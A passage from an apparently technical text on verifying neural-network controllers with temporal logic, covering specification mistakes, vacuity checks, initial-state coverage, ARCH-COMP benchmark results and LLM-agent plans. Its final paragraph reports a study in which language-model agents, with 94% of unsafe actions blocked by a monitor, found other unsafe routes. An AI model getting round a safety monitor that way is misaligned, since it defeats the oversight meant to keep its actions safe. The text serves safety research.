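A pole that leans 20 degrees to the negative side satisfies the formula, as long as the cart stays near the centre. A proof of the formula therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the two-layer agent keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. The condition on the pole's angle θ should be −ε ≤ θ ≤ ε.

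The description of the starting position also has a mistake. It gives the vertical pole an angle of π/2, but angles in the model range only from −2π/15 to 2π/15. With that starting angle, every agent would violate all four versions of the formula before its first action. The experiment presumably used 0, the usual value for an upright pole. If the program does contain the two-sided condition, the results are about balance after all, but a reader cannot tell from the paper whether it does.

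The 2019 pendulum formula, ○^n(θ > −ε), also bounds the angle on only one side. The pendulum starts upright or leaning right, with no leftward velocity, so the formula tests only whether the agent pushes it too far left. An agent that always pushes right would pass every test in that paper while the pendulum falls over.

Before verifying a trained network, the specifier can run the formula on a few deliberately bad agents, such as one that does nothing and one that always pushes the same way. If a bad agent passes, the formula is too weak. Evaluating the formula by hand on one good path can reveal that it is too strict, for example because the starting angle already violates it. In a symmetrical task, the specifier can also mirror the formula and check whether the requirement stays the same.

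### True for the wrong reason

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the small system satisfies □(x ≥ 2 → ○(x ≤ −5)) because x never reaches 2. Computer scientists call such a formula vacuously true. The proof is correct, but we can't use it to predict how the agent would react if x did reach 2.

A misplaced bracket can have the same effect. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use the example of a robot that must never enter a conference room while it is busy. They print the requirement as

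□Busy ⇒ ¬Conference.

By the usual convention, the □ in □Busy ⇒ ¬Conference applies only to "Busy", so the formula means that if the room is busy at every step, the robot is not in it at step 0. The robot may still enter at any later step. If the room is free even once, the condition is false, so the formula holds even if the robot interrupts every meeting. The intended formula is □(Busy ⇒ ¬Conference).

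To detect vacuity, the specifier can use the verifier to search for a path on which the condition occurs. For "respond to every alarm", this means checking □¬Alarm. If □¬Alarm holds, no path contains an alarm and the response formula is vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a path with an alarm, and the specifier can inspect it to see whether the alarm is the kind the requirement is about.

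The model's constraints may also contradict each other, in which case it has no paths and every formula holds vacuously. This can be checked by solving the constraints without the negated formula. If the solver shows that no path exists, the model is empty.

Contradictions that affect only some paths are harder to notice. The 2018 pendulum model limits the angular velocity to between −8 and 8, but its update rule can produce values outside this range. At θ = π/2 and v = 7.9 with no torque, the next velocity would be 8.65. The standard simulation clips this value to 8. If a verifier instead treats the range as a constraint, it drops the path from the search, along with any violation that follows. The specifier should check that every state in the model has a successor.

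### Thresholds, horizons and starting states

A formula can have the right logical structure but use the wrong numerical bounds. The Cart Pole experiment used bounds of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees on the pole's angle. The standard version of the task counts the pole as fallen at 12 degrees, so a formula verified with the 18-degree bound would still allow states in which the agent has already failed.

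An engineer can have the solver maximise the angle instead of testing a few thresholds. The maximum is the smallest bound that holds, and the difference between it and the real limit is the largest model error the proof can tolerate. If the limit is 12 degrees and the model's angle is never wrong by more than 1 degree, the engineer must prove a bound of 11 degrees.

A specification must also be precise about when a condition has to hold. The Lunar Lander formula ○^t(|θ| < ε) concerns only step t. A lander that tips over at step 3 and recovers by step 5 satisfies it for t = 5, so a requirement that covers every step up to t needs □^{≤t}.

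Finally, a proof covers only the initial states in the model. ARCH-COMP has its own Cart Pole benchmark, in which the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10. CORA verified it only after its developers had shrunk the range of each of the four starting coordinates to 40% of its original width. The proof therefore covers about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original set's volume.

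Counterexamples need a similar check. In one experiment, the 2018 pendulum paper restricts the initial angle to between −π/8 and −π/16, but the counterexample starts at −0.049 (about −π/64), which is outside that range. Either the range or the trace must be a misprint.

### Properties of a single decision

Most verification tools check only single decisions. A VNN-LIB query gives them a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs, and they search for an input in X that the network maps to an output in Y. Y normally contains the unsafe outputs, so if the search finds nothing, the network is safe on X.

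It is easy to confuse safe and unsafe outputs when writing a specification. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their example of a robot facing an obstacle, Y contains the outputs for which the robot turns away. A tool that follows their definition would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turns away. Their definition for methods based on bounds has a different problem, because it reports a violation only if *all* the outputs within the bounds are unsafe. A policy that is unsafe for a single input would therefore pass. To prove safety, a method must show that the bounds contain no unsafe outputs.

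Even a correct query of this kind can miss a crash. Suppose a network passes the test "if the cart's position is at least 9, brake with full force". A cart that reaches position 9 with a velocity of 2 has 1 metre left before the track ends at 10, but after one second of braking it would be at 9 + 2 − 0.5 = 10.5. Each decision meets the requirement, but the agent brakes too late. A closed-loop formula such as □(p ≤ 9.9) exposes the failure because it constrains the cart's position instead of the network's action.

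A property of one decision can still imply safety for ever if someone has worked out what the environment does with the action. In the small system, take the property

if |x| ≤ 1, then |x + a| ≤ 0.9.

The property relates the network's input x to its output a and doesn't involve time. The next state is x + a + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in magnitude, so any network with this property keeps |x| ≤ 1 forever. The interval [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant, and the tool only has to check the network's part of the argument.

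*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, describes a general version of this method, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first use a theorem prover to show that a range of control actions is safe. They then derive a requirement on single decisions from that proof, and any network that meets it has the same safety guarantee for unlimited time. Its developers demonstrated VerSAILLE on aircraft collision avoidance. The method avoids the growth of errors over many steps, but engineers have to find the safe range of actions and prove it safe.

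### The size of verified systems

The experiments with temporal formulas for agents with memory have used small networks, with one or two layers of 8 to 32 recurrent units each, and at most 20 steps.

The tools in ARCH-COMP handle larger systems, but only feed-forward controllers. In 2026 four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. The table lists some of the larger benchmarks, with results for controllers that update at fixed intervals.

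| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | three tools proved it |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | two tools proved it, one could not |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no tool proved or refuted it |

According to Sasaki and colleagues, the networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than some that researchers can verify in isolation. For the quadrotor, one tool had to split the set of initial states into 1,024 parts. Another, JuliaReach, succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide. Because six coordinates vary at the start, its result covers a trillionth of the original volume.

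The number of steps can matter more than the number of neurons. The Cart Pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps, and each step can loosen the bounds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools failed on the controller.

Training also affects how hard an agent is to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds on a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds on one of the same size trained on sets of possible states. An engineer who plans to verify an agent may therefore gain more by changing the training than by changing the solver.

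Almost all of the competition's requirements would fit into bounded LTL_ℝ if they applied only at the control steps. For instance, the safe distance between two cars is a linear function of the rear car's speed. Spacecraft docking is the exception, because its speed limit grows with the Euclidean distance from the target, which is nonlinear. At the corner of the initial set closest to this limit, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. Replacing the circle of permitted velocities with an inscribed 16-sided polygon would lower the limit there to 0.3956, so the requirement would fail in the initial state.

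The competition distributes its requirements as plain text and has no common language for them. Sasaki and colleagues propose a standard format for closed loops, similar to VNN-LIB, that could specify the initial states, the type of property and the control period. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties among the open problems for verifying networks. For reinforcement learning, it adds the difficulty of building a correct and useful model of the environment.

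### Agents built on language models

Temporal logic for language-model agents has a different kind of atom. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, such as calls to software tools. Their formulas use propositions about these actions and the states in which they occur. For example, the rule that an agent must log in before it reads any data is

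(¬read U login) ∨ □¬read.

The second half of the formula allows an agent that never reads data to skip the login. The atoms "read" and "login" are events that happen or don't, so linear inequalities are of little use. There is usually no equation for the next state either. A tool can check one finished plan or monitor one run, but S ⊨ φ requires covering every run, which a tool cannot easily do.

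Writing the correct formula is a problem here too. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of a language model's translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure a good result. In one study, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.
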